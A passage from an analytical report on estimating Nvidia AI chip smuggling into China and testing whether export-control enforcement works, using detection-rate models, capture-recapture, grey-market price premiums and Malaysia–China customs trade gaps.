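Nvidia's denial that there was any evidence was hard to defend even in 2025, since several newspapers had already interviewed sellers and photographed the goods. Its claim about scale depends on what smuggling is compared with. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's stock, which is small relative to Nvidia's sales. It is also roughly a third of the computing power inside China, which the controls exist to limit. Before publishing its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI partly supported Nvidia's position by arguing that smuggling seemed unlikely to supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to come near the large American cloud providers.

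### Why the estimates can't show an effect of enforcement

Epoch AI's median estimates imply that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025. The H20 ban and growing demand for chips make a rise likely, but the ranges for the two years overlap between 189,000 and 419,000 H100e.

An effect of enforcement would be even harder to detect. If an estimate for 2026 had the same relative uncertainty as the one for 2025, the median would have to fall 85%, from 480,000 chips to about 70,000, before the two ranges stopped overlapping. Cutting smuggling by a third would be a great success, but this comparison would not detect it. Requiring that the ranges not overlap is a strict test, and an analyst could estimate the ratio between two years more precisely than either year's total if the detection rate stayed the same. But more enforcement is supposed to raise the detection rate, so the analyst can't assume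 it stays the same.

The diversion estimate can rise when detection improves, even if smuggling hasn't increased. It rearranges the identity from the first section, dividing the cases that came to light by an assumed detection rate. With that rate fixed at 25%, the estimate is the size of the known cases, discounted and multiplied by four. If investigators uncover a new scheme that moved 10,000 H100e, the estimate rises by about 32,000, even though the smuggling had already happened.

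Including the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases raises the estimated total from 96,000 to about 610,000 H100e. The other ten cases add up to about 30,000 H100e, and the 96,000 comes from applying the same arithmetic to them alone. If 610,000 is right, the true detection rate before those two cases came out was about 4%, so an analyst who assumed 25% would have been wrong by a factor of six. The Supermicro indictment also raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. In 2023 Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, and their later estimate was 11 times that.

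A government that stopped investigating would therefore seem to have reduced smuggling.

Epoch AI also publishes the estimate by quarter, but the 2024 quarterly figures can't be used to tell whether a new rule or a big arrest affected smuggling. Epoch AI spread the annual total across the quarters in line with Nvidia's production of H100s three months earlier, so the figures rise steadily, as H100 production did.

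The count of sellers is a more promising measure of change because it doesn't depend on how many cases officials bring. Grunewald and Fist searched named platforms for two named chips, and someone could repeat the same search every quarter with little effort. A fall in listings might mean less smuggling, or that sellers had moved to private chat groups, which would be displacement to another method. Even so, a consistent series would show trends better than a new model with new assumptions each year.

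### Measuring detection by capture and recapture

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch 100, mark them and put them back. If they later catch another 100 and find 10 marked ones, about a tenth of the fish carry marks, so the lake holds about 1,000. With n1 and n2 for the sizes of the two catches and m for the number in both,

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

The same method could in principle estimate how many smuggling schemes exist, with two lists of known cases in place of the two catches. Epoch AI has two lists. Its diversion list has 12 entries. Its resale list has 6 distinct ones, leaving out general remarks about the market and one seller whose sales another entry already includes. Five cases are on both lists, so

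N = 12 × 6 ÷ 5 = 14.4

The formula's estimate must be too low. The two lists contain 13 different cases between them, so the formula implies that journalists and prosecutors have found about 90% of all chip-smuggling schemes and that only one or two remain unknown. But the Wall Street Journal alone counted more than 70 distributors.

The formula fails because it needs two independent lists, and these share their sources. The five cases are on both because a reporter described each deal in full, from the purchase abroad to the buyer in China, and Epoch AI entered it twice. This overlap makes the total too low. The total is also too low because large schemes are more likely to be on any list, while a careful small smuggler may be on none. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes more elaborate models that allow for links between lists and differences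 between individuals. These models need far more than 13 cases, and the Quebec estimate used thousands of arrests.

Serial numbers would make the method more useful, because an analyst could count chips instead of smuggling schemes. Suppose investigators have the serial numbers of 2,000 chips that passed through known shell companies, and researchers collect 1,000 from photographs and second-hand sales in China. If 20 numbers match, the estimate is 100,000 smuggled chips. The researchers would have to collect theirs without following the investigators' leads. Grunewald and Fist have proposed a rule that would help, requiring owners to tell BIS, with serial numbers, whenever more than 100 controlled chips change hands or location within three months.

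### Measuring detection from repeat attempts

US officials have a similar problem at the Mexican border, where they know how many people they apprehend but not how many get past them. They estimate the second number using the fact that many of the people they send back try again.

Suppose the Border Patrol has probability a of catching each person who crosses, and each person it sends back has probability r of trying again. Of 1,000 people caught once, 1,000 × r try again, and officers catch 1,000 × r × a of them a second time. Fingerprints show who has been caught before, so officials can observe r × a. Dividing that by r gives a, the chance of being caught.

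The result then depends on r, which can't be measured from fingerprints. Early studies assumed everyone keeps trying until they succeed, so r is 1. The National Academies' *Administrative Data on Undocumented Migration Across U.S. Borders* rejects that assumption because a survey of returned migrants shows that some give up. Bryan Roberts, who worked on official estimates using such a survey, reports in a Cato Institute article that 11% of the Mexicans whom officials returned in 2005 gave up, compared with 60% in 2015. Over the same period, the chance of being caught rose from about 40% to 55%.

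| | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who try again (r) | 89% | 40% |
| Chance of being caught (a) | 40% | 55% |
| Share officials catch again (r × a) | 36% | 22% |

The Border Patrol had become better at catching people and more people were giving up, but the last row alone makes it look as though the agency had become worse at catching them. The same could happen with chips. If deterrence worked and fewer brokers returned after a refused order, investigators would meet fewer of them twice, and their record would look worse.

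The border estimates have problems even with all these data. The Department of Homeland Security estimated that it caught 66% of people in fiscal 2020 (range 60% to 74%). GAO found that the department had not reassessed its model of who gives up since 2016, although the people crossing had changed a great deal. The model covered only about a fifth of apprehensions because it left out non-Mexicans, among others. The department could not produce an estimate for 2021 because the survey stopped during the pandemic.

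For chips, the closest equivalent to an apprehension is a refused or detained order that leaves the buyer free to try elsewhere. If distributors and BIS pooled their records, they could count the refused buyers they caught trying again. Suppose they refuse 200 buyers and later catch 60 of them trying again. The share who try again multiplied by the chance of detection is then 30%. If 90% of refused buyers try again, the chance of detection is 33%, but if only half do, it is 60%.

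Repeat buyers are harder to recognise than repeat migrants, whose fingerprints stay the same, because a broker can set up a new company in a few days. Anyone using the pooled records would have to match delivery addresses, owners and data centres, and would count brokers who successfully disguised themselves as having given up. No survey covers whether smugglers plan to try again. A refused broker also learns which questions to expect, so the second attempt may be harder to catch than the first.

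Test orders avoid most of these problems. The National Academies' appendix describes a similar test at the border, in which recruits try to cross and officials count how many the Border Patrol catches. BIS could have undercover buyers order servers through newly formed companies with the usual warning signs and record how many orders the distributors refuse or report. If distributors refused or reported 10 of 40 orders, the estimated detection rate would be 25%, with a 90% range of about 16% to 38%. That is much narrower than the 10% to 80% in Epoch AI's text. The test would measure detection only at the point of sale, so BIS would still have to estimate how often officials or journalists find the chips later.

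## Grey-market prices during the H20 ban of 2025

Smugglers want payment for the risk of losing the goods or going to prison. If that risk rises, restricted chips should cost more in China relative to their price in the legal market. The difference is called the grey-market premium. Unlike a count of smuggling cases, it should also reflect shipments that officials never discover, and calculating it doesn't require guessing a detection rate.

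But grey-market prices also rise for reasons unrelated to risk. When the United States stopped sales of the H20 between April and July 2025, the ban mainly increased demand for smuggled chips. The much larger price rise in 2026 seems partly due to enforcement, though it is hard to say how much reflects fear of punishment.

### What a smuggler has to charge

Suppose a broker buys servers legally outside China for $550,000 each. That is roughly the US price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to the Reuters journalists Pan, Mo and Chen (2026). Suppose also that freight, false paperwork and a front company cost $50,000 per server. If officials seize one server in ten, the nine that arrive have to pay for all ten:

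break-even price = (legal price + other costs) ÷ (1 − share seized)

| Share seized | Break-even price | Premium over $550,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $600,000 | 9% |
| 10% | $667,000 | 21% |
| 20% | $750,000 | 36% |
| 40% | $1,000,000 | 82% |
| 80% | $3,000,000 | 445% |

The risk of prison also raises the break-even price, and the increase per server depends on how many servers the broker ships. A broker who would want $20 million to accept a prison sentence, and who has a 5% chance of getting one each year, faces an expected cost of $1 million a year. That adds $10,000 per server if the broker ships 100 servers a year, and $1 million if the broker ships only one. The threat of prison should therefore deter small smugglers more than large ones, unless investigators are much more likely to find the large ones.

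Smugglers lose much less from a refused order than from a seizure. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case in which prosecutors allege that three people ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. A company's compliance checks stopped the purchase. The group then tried to buy another 500, and that deal failed too. They apparently lost time but no hardware, so checks at the point of sale can prevent a lot of smuggling while adding little to the grey-market premium.

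If smugglers at least break even, the formula also gives a ceiling on the share of servers they expect to lose, based on the price in China. At $1 million a server, that ceiling is 40%. The true share could be far lower, because the price may also include a large profit.

### What happened to drug prices

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman applied this reasoning to the drug trade in *Risks and Prices* (1986). They thought pressure on importers would have only modest effects on the retail price, because most of what a user pays is added after the drug has entered the country. If cocaine costs $10 at the border and $100 on the street, enforcement that adds $5 to the importer's costs might raise the street price by only about 5%. They also noted that many of a trafficker's risks come from other traffickers.

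The United States then greatly increased drug enforcement, though not as an experiment. According to *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010), a drug dealer's risk of prison rose fivefold or more. The standard theory predicts that this would raise prices, but cocaine and heroin prices fell substantially.

Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor's *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?* offers one possible explanation for why drug prices fell despite extra enforcement. A dealer's reputation for violence affects both the dealer's own costs and those of rivals. Someone else can inherit that position, so removing a dealer doesn't simply make the trade more expensive, as it would in the textbook model. It is also possible that drugs became cheaper to produce and transport, and that prices would have fallen further without the extra enforcement.

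Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the research and found that prohibition itself raises drug prices far above legal-market levels. They found little evidence that increasing the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises them further. The studies are few and have serious problems, so this is weak evidence that enforcement has no effect on price. For chips, it suggests that a premium alone shows only that the controls make chips harder to get, and that any effect of tougher enforcement would have to be judged from changes in the premium.

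The effect may be stronger for chips, because a seized B300 server costs its owner over half a million dollars, while a seized cocaine shipment is cheap to replace at the source.

*The effect of variation in high-level domestic drug enforcement* distinguishes two ways that enforcement can raise prices. Enforcement can act like a tax, making every shipment more expensive, or it can create a short-run scarcity. The scarcity should fade as new suppliers replace those arrested, and high prices speed this up by attracting newcomers. Only the tax-like effect could be evidence of lasting deterrence.

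### Before, during and after the H20 ban

The evidence for 2024 and 2025 is a handful of prices for different products. Before the ban, some restricted chips were cheaper to use in China than in the United States. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* reports that the Financial Times found Chinese data centres renting out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the US. This suggests that older chips weren't scarce, but it doesn't show that the controls had no effect on price, because Nvidia could legally sell A100s to China until 2022 and many may have arrived before then.

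Buyers of smuggled chips paid more than the legal price. Epoch AI lists one broker whose 2,000 or so chips were worth about $50 million at the maker's price and sold for $103 million, a markup of 106%. Another broker's 4,800 chips were worth $180 million and sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%. Part of the difference comes from the maker's prices in Epoch AI's figures, which work out to $25,000 per chip for the first broker and $37,500 for the second, perhaps because one price is for chips and the other for complete servers. At $25,000 per chip, the second markup would be 92%.

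The H20 was already scarce before the ban. In March 2025 the Chinese server maker H3C warned customers of a shortage, and a distributor said chips promised to them had gone to buyers who paid more, according to Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*. Reuters had reported in January that US officials were considering curbs on the chip, so customers may have been stocking up. Early 2025 is therefore a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the ban.

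Smugglers sold at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips in China in three months of the ban, and the B200 was widely available, according to the Financial Times investigation summarised in The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. Epoch AI says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, but this is a general range, not a measurement for those months.

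The $1 billion in known smuggling, even at inflated prices, came to less than a third of the H20 sales lost to the ban. Nvidia had sold China almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban, or at least $3.4 billion every three months. Some of the smuggling would probably have happened anyway, since many buyers wanted a B200 whether or not they could get an H20.

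The United States lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025, and demand for grey-market chips seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI considers it unclear whether grey-market sales recovered.

These price changes don't show whether the controls deterred smuggling. The ban removed a legal substitute, which should raise the price of smuggled chips even if the risk of smuggling stays the same, and lifting the ban should lower the price for the same reason. A researcher who saw the premium rise in April and fall in July could easily conclude that enforcement had got tougher and then weaker.

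### The price rise of 2026

B300 server prices are a better series because they follow one product for about a year. Pan and colleagues relied on four unnamed industry sources. *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* (Thubron) relays June prices that Chinese chip traders gave the Financial Times. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a November price, and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relays a December price from the South China Morning Post.

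| Date | Price in China | Premium over the US price | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan ($586,000) | 17% | Industry sources (Pan and colleagues) |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1.02 million) | 86% | Industry sources (Pan and colleagues) |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.18 million) | 114% | Chip traders (Thubron) |
| November 2026 | $2.8 million | 409% | Black-market price for a "rack" (Downing) |
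| December 2026 | $3 million | 445% | Black-market quote (方) |

The premiums use a US price of $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 afterwards, both from Pan and colleagues. Thubron gives a US price of about $400,000, which would make the June premium 194%. The US price may also have changed since April, so the last two premiums are rough estimates.

The first large rise is the most likely to be an effect of enforcement. According to Pan and colleagues, prices had been climbing since early 2026 and then rose sharply after the March prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. If the break-even formula explained the whole premium, the share of servers that smugglers expected to lose would have risen from 6% in late 2025 to about 41% in April. That is hard to believe because BIS recorded only 232 seizures across all goods in fiscal 2025. Much of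 the premium therefore probably comes from scarcity, and that part is profit for anyone who still has servers to sell.

The prices of older chips support this. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that A100 servers tripled in price, to as much as 600,000 yuan. Many of these five-year-old machines must already have been in China, so their owners faced no risk at the border. The price of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from around 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. Buyers who couldn't get a B300 seem to have settled for weaker hardware, which is displacement to another target, probably of the benign kind.

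The November and December prices are much less reliable. A rack can hold several servers, so Downing's $2.8 million may not be for the same product as the $1.18 million in June. The December figure is a quote, not a sale price, and resellers in Shenzhen said the B300 was out of stock.

Rents provide a rough check on the $3 million price. In April, a B300 server cost 7 million yuan to buy and up to 190,000 yuan a month to rent on a one-year contract, so the purchase price equalled about 37 months' rent. At $3 million, or about 20 million yuan, rent would have to be around 550,000 yuan a month to keep the same ratio. Rents may have risen a lot since April, but unless they have nearly tripled, either buyers have become much more optimistic about future rents or few people are paying $3 million.

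If the 9 November and 3 December figures are for the same product, the price rose only 7% between those dates. Most of the increase since June would then have come before BIS issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, and the rule could explain that part only to the extent that traders expected it.

### Reading price and quantity together

A price is much more informative alongside the number of chips sold:

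| | More chips sold | Fewer chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price | Demand grew | Supply got harder, perhaps because of enforcement |
| Lower price | Supply got easier | Demand weakened |

The H20 ban probably belongs in the top left cell, because smuggling seems to have grown while buyers paid well above the legal price. Cocaine and heroin in the United States belong in the bottom row.

The top right seems to fit 2026 best, but nobody has counted the sales. Reuters' sources said black-market supply was drying up. The December report said Shenzhen resellers had no B300s left, but a week earlier *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) said the servers were still on offer in China. Demand was also growing quickly. The Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu, along with Alibaba's Qwen, each reported that the amount of text their models processed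 had grown as much as six- or sevenfold between December and February or March.

When supply and demand both change, the price alone can't show whether sales rose or fell. Suppose the price of a smuggled B300 server rises from 4 million to 7 million yuan. If Chinese buyers spend the same total as before, they get 43% fewer servers, but if they spend twice as much, they get 14% more.

Fear of punishment can also lower the price by discouraging buyers. Pan and colleagues report that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books because they worry about US sanctions. Since deterring sellers raises the price, a control that deterred buyers and sellers equally could leave the premium unchanged. Sales would fall whether the control deterred buyers, sellers or both, so an estimate of the quantity sold matters more than the price.

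### What else moves the price

Legal sales of the H200 should reduce the premium, but only if the chips arrive. By the end of April 2026 both governments had approved exports, but Nvidia had not shipped any. Pan and colleagues report that this uncertainty helped push up the price of the B300. When Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in the autumn, buyers again had a reason to use the grey market.

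China's own policy pushes grey-market prices up and down. James attributes the summer's price rise to both the US crackdown and a Chinese customs freeze on legally approved chips. Such a freeze raises the price of smuggled chips even without US enforcement. But Beijing has also been steering companies towards domestic chips, which reduces demand for Nvidia's.

More output from Huawei would lower the premium in the same way. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that some of China's largest technology companies were scrambling for Huawei chips in April, after a new AI model suggested that the chips could perform very well. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have since begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, 方 reports. If the premium falls in 2027, it may be because these purchases replaced smuggled chips, so the fall alone wouldn't show that smuggling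 has become easier.

A shortage of advanced memory can raise the price of servers everywhere, since each B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it. The shortage probably also limits how many chips Huawei can make, which keeps up Chinese demand for Nvidia's. Using the premium instead of the price in China removes the first effect but not the second.

The 86% premium also understates what buyers give up. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so a smuggled server is worth less than a legal one.

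Comparing rents in China and the United States is the best available way to remove the effect of worldwide changes in demand. Since mid-November, B300 rents in China have risen by nearly 10%, according to 方. In the United States they fell by about 7% between October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. Rising demand for AI everywhere would have raised both. Sellers were also offering thousands of B300s outside China, Stan reports, and two sources said these had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tighter controls should produce both a build-up of chips outside China and higher rents inside it. However, the US decline may have begun before the rule, and a few weeks of data could easily be misleading.

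That evidence is still more about supply than deterrence. Nvidia had reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, so brokers there may have had fewer to divert, whether or not they feared prison.

### Sales to Russia

Researchers could run another test on Russia, because the United States restricted Russian access to advanced chips after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They could compare what Chinese exporters charge Russian buyers for a controlled product with what they charge buyers in countries that face no controls. A worldwide shortage would raise both prices, so a larger gap between them would suggest that supplying Russia had become riskier or more expensive. If the prices are calculated from customs data, though, a shipment of better chips under the same product code would look like a price rise.

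Advertisements show that brokers pay attention to the rules. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (2026) found Chinese companies offering restricted Nvidia hardware to Russian buyers on the messaging service Telegram. In October one of them, Runli Tech, advertised 80 B300 servers located in Malaysia. On 19 November, the day the new BIS rule took effect, it warned customers that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed legal re-export. Researchers could regularly ask such sellers for quotes to find out whether they raise prices when they issue warnings like this one.

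## Malaysia's permit rule and the gap in trade statistics

A server that travels from Malaysia to China should appear in two sets of customs records, as a Malaysian export and as a Chinese import. If a smuggler hides it from one customs service but not the other, the two totals won't match. The difference, called the trade gap, could provide an estimate of how much is being smuggled, which grey-market prices can't.

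*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz, found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports in July 2025, so comparing the gap before and after that month might show whether the rule reduced smuggling. But the gap could also shrink because smugglers changed routes or disguised their paperwork better.

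### A method from research on tax evasion

The best-known study of this kind is *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), by the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei. For each product, they compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. Importers who under-declared goods to avoid Chinese taxes created a gap between the two figures.

Recording mistakes also produce gaps, but they would not be expected to rise with the tax rate, as Fisman and Wei found the gap did. Each extra percentage point of tax was associated with about 3% more evasion, so a 40% tax would produce a gap about a third larger than a 30% tax. The gap was smaller where closely related products also carried high taxes, which suggests that some importers relabelled goods as a similar product with a lower tax.

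Servers shipped from Malaysia to China are missing from the exporter's records instead of the importer's. This fits the incentives, because selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China. A Chinese importer therefore had little reason to lie, while a broker re-exporting the chips from Malaysia without a US licence had a strong reason not to declare them.

The $3.2 billion difference covers one product and one pair of countries, so on its own it lacks the check that Fisman and Wei got by comparing products with different tax rates. An analyst could build a similar check by repeating the comparison for laptops and disk drives, which need no licence. Chinese customs recorded about six times the value of servers that Malaysia did. If the ratio for laptops were also about six, something other than chip smuggling would explain most of the gap.

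Juniewicz describes the pattern as "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggling, which is weaker than saying that smuggling caused it. $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 H100e at $25,000 per H100, or about 180,000 at the price per unit of computing power in the alleged Supermicro scheme. The whole gap would then be between a fifth and just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling in the two years. Even if Malaysia had closed its route completely, most of the estimated smuggling would have been through other routes.

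One alleged case could explain roughly half of the gap. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI values the missing chips at about $1.7 billion. Nobody has proved that they went to China. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of the country (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

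Tracing individual shipments gives much smaller numbers. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used export trade data to find restricted chips reaching China through those two countries. The shipments that C4ADS traced add up to only 0.4% of the gap. Either shipment records miss nearly all the smuggling or much of the gap isn't smuggling. The first seems more likely, since smugglers don't usually declare restricted chips by name.

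### The same trade in BIS's slides

BIS has looked at Chinese import data too. Kevin Coyne, in *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*, a slide presentation by the director of the bureau's Office of Technology Evaluation, reports these changes between November 2023 and December 2024:

| Chinese imports per month | November 2023 | December 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Malaysia, code 8471.50 (includes GPU servers) | $33.6 million | $405 million | 1,105% |
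| From Vietnam, code 8473.30 (computer parts, including GPUs) | $334 million | $658 million | 97% |

The slide gives 91.4% for Vietnam, which would be right if the starting figure were $344 million, so one of its numbers is probably a typo.

These are import totals, so they show that trade grew but don't show a gap. Comparing two single months is also risky. If the slides and Juniewicz used the same customs codes, imports from Malaysia in December 2024 were 2.7 times the average of the other 23 months and made up about 11% of the two-year total. Anyone who used that month as a baseline would probably find a fall afterwards, with or without a permit rule.

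US export data don't help much, because Nvidia's chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan and few of them pass through US customs on the way to Malaysia. Coyne reports that US exports of GPUs to Malaysia rose more than twentyfold, from $834,500 in July 2024 to $19.7 million in January 2025. But $19.7 million is only about 5% of the value of the servers that China imported from Malaysia a month earlier.

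Taiwan's records are more useful. They show GPU shipments to Malaysia of $4.9 billion in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Malaysia therefore received easily enough chips to account for the gap, though most of them may be in Malaysian data centres.

### How a gap can appear without smuggling

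Chinese customs lists imports by the country that produced the goods, while Malaysian customs lists exports by the country where it expects them to go. If a factory in the Malaysian state of Johor assembles a server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it on to China, then China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The server adds to the gap between the two countries' statistics even if every declaration was honest.

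Johor makes a lot of servers. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production there in 2023, and Supermicro's new plant, which can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, began shipping at the end of 2024. Those dates roughly match the beginning and end of the period Coyne chose. Coyne's slides also mention new factories in Vietnam, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand. Servers with ordinary processors can go to China legally, and so could servers with H20s until April 2025.

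The same recording rule can hide smuggling. If a broker flies a Taiwanese-built server through Kuala Lumpur, China should record it as Taiwanese, and the gap with Malaysia stays the same. The gap can therefore include honest trade and miss smuggled servers. Hong Kong lists re-exports by country of origin, so an analyst could correct part of the error by subtracting Malaysian-made servers that reached China through Hong Kong.

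Free trade zones cause a similar problem. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) explains that goods in such a zone have technically not entered the country, so traders can regroup and redirect them without paying local duties. Trade statistics generally leave out goods that are only in transit, so a trader can fly a server in, change its paperwork and send it to another country without it appearing in Malaysia's export figures.

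Customs codes are also too broad. Code 8471.50 covers both a cheap office server and a machine with eight B300s, and two customs officers may reasonably put the same machine under different codes. Coyne raises this problem for refrigeration equipment used in quantum computers. Chinese purchases under the relevant code fell 31.8% after the United States imposed a control, but according to the slides the trade data are inconclusive because no code is specific to that equipment. The same caution applies to the server figures. Coyne recommends matching customs codes more closely to the categories in the export rules.

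Differences in declared value can also widen the gap, even when both countries record every server. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which adds a few percent, and the grey-market premium can add far more. If a broker declares a server at $550,000 when it leaves Malaysia and the Chinese buyer declares the $1.1 million it paid, the gap is $550,000 even though both countries recorded the server. In 2026, when grey-market prices roughly doubled in a few months, the gap could have grown in dollars while the number of smuggled servers fell. Comparing the number of units, or their weight, would avoid this problem.

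Malaysia's electronics trade has grown so fast that a small percentage error in the data can look like a large gap in dollars. Exports of electrical and electronic products in October 2026 were 58.5 billion ringgit (about $14 billion) higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 61.1 pct in October to record high* (2026). The gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures in 2024 and 2025 averaged about $133 million a month, less than 1% of that increase. The ratio of the two countries' figures, Chinese to Malaysian, is therefore a better measure than the dollar difference, which can grow just because trade does.

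### The permit rule as a before-and-after test

*Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (The Diplomat, 2025) pointed out in June 2025 that servers with Nvidia chips were not on Malaysia's list of controlled items. On 14 July, the trade ministry began requiring a permit for "all exports, transships and transits" of high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (AFP, 2025). The ministry said the rule would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

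Exporters must also give at least 30 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) describes this as a general duty. The law firm Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* limits it to people who know or believe that the chips may be put to a restricted use. Under the narrower duty, a broker who claims not to know where the chips will end up might avoid giving notice but would still need a permit.

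The rule covers only chips leaving Malaysia. Importing them requires no licence, and data centres don't have to disclose their customers, Teoh reports. The ministry therefore has no list of licensed imports to compare with its export permits. In November 2026, sixteen months after the rule began, the ministry said it was checking with customs whether any imported chips had since left the country. A few days later, a deputy minister told parliament about a review of AI chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). If the review matches the serial numbers of arriving chips with export permits, it will be a much better measure than the trade gap.

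A before-and-after test of the rule would have to deal with several other changes in the same few months:

- In March 2025 the trade minister said that Malaysia planned to tighten its rules, Fortune (2025) reports. Brokers had almost four months to hurry shipments through or find another route.
- In April the H20 ban began. Taiwan's GPU shipments to Malaysia reached a record in the same month, perhaps partly because buyers were stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May.
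- Between April and May, according to the Supermicro indictment as summarised by Epoch AI, servers worth $510 million reached China. That is nearly four months' worth of the average Malaysian gap from one alleged scheme.
- In July, the month that Malaysia's rule began, the H20 ban ended.
- In August US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with shipping AI chips to China through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore.

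A fall in the gap after July 2025 could mean that the permits worked, that Chinese buyers went back to legal H20s, or that the August charges frightened freight companies. Juniewicz's two-year total can't separate these explanations because more than 18 of its 24 months came before the rule. Monthly figures would show when the gap changed but wouldn't establish the cause.

The permit rule also changed the reasons to lie. Before July 2025, a broker could declare a re-export to Malaysian customs without breaking a Malaysian chip rule. Afterwards, an honest declaration without a permit was an admission. In this invented example, $30 million of legal servers a month always appear in both countries' records, and everything else is smuggled:

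| Monthly figures, $ million | Smuggled | Chinese record | Malaysian record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule, brokers declare 20 of the 120 in Malaysia | 120 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| After the rule, brokers declare none of it in Malaysia | 120 | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Brokers also hide half of it from Chinese customs | 120 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Smuggling halves, and brokers hide it only in Malaysia | 60 | 90 | 30 | 60 |

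In the second row the gap grows although smuggling hasn't. The last two rows produce identical statistics from very different amounts of smuggling.

The third row is a realistic worry. Chinese customs has since held up even legally approved chips, so importers now have a reason to mislabel servers on arrival, and they know that analysts are watching the gap. Fisman and Wei's finding about relabelling suggests comparing imports under the server code with imports of "computer parts". If the first fall while the second rise by a similar amount, importers have probably relabelled the servers.

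### Other routes in the same months

Even a real fall in smuggling through Malaysia would mean little if the chips went through Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia, Singapore or Hong Kong instead. Checking for rerouting requires the same calculation for each of those places, month by month, before and after July 2025.

Coyne charts China's server imports from Taiwan, Vietnam, Malaysia, the United States, Singapore and Mexico, and its parts imports from Vietnam, South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines and Malaysia. Neither chart includes Thailand, Indonesia or Hong Kong. Both end in December 2024, half a year before the permit rule, so they can't show its effect. C4ADS traced too few shipments to show a monthly trend.

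Vietnam would be the hardest case to interpret. China's imports of computer parts from Vietnam had nearly doubled in the 13 months before the end of 2024, so a further rise in late 2025 could be trade diverted from Malaysia or continued growth. Trade through Hong Kong is better measured with Hong Kong's own re-export figures, because China would record most goods arriving from there under the country that made them. A smuggler who mislabels servers would distort those figures too.

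### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs officers twice seized servers in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport in 2026. The details come from The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars, and Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

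| | 5 June | 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value | 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million) | about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million) |
| Value per server | about $180,000 | about $407,000 |
| Description on the paperwork | "computer components" | electric components |

Both shipments were going from one Asian country to another without the permit that Malaysia now requires. Officials haven't named the destination. They believe the group behind the October shipment made five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

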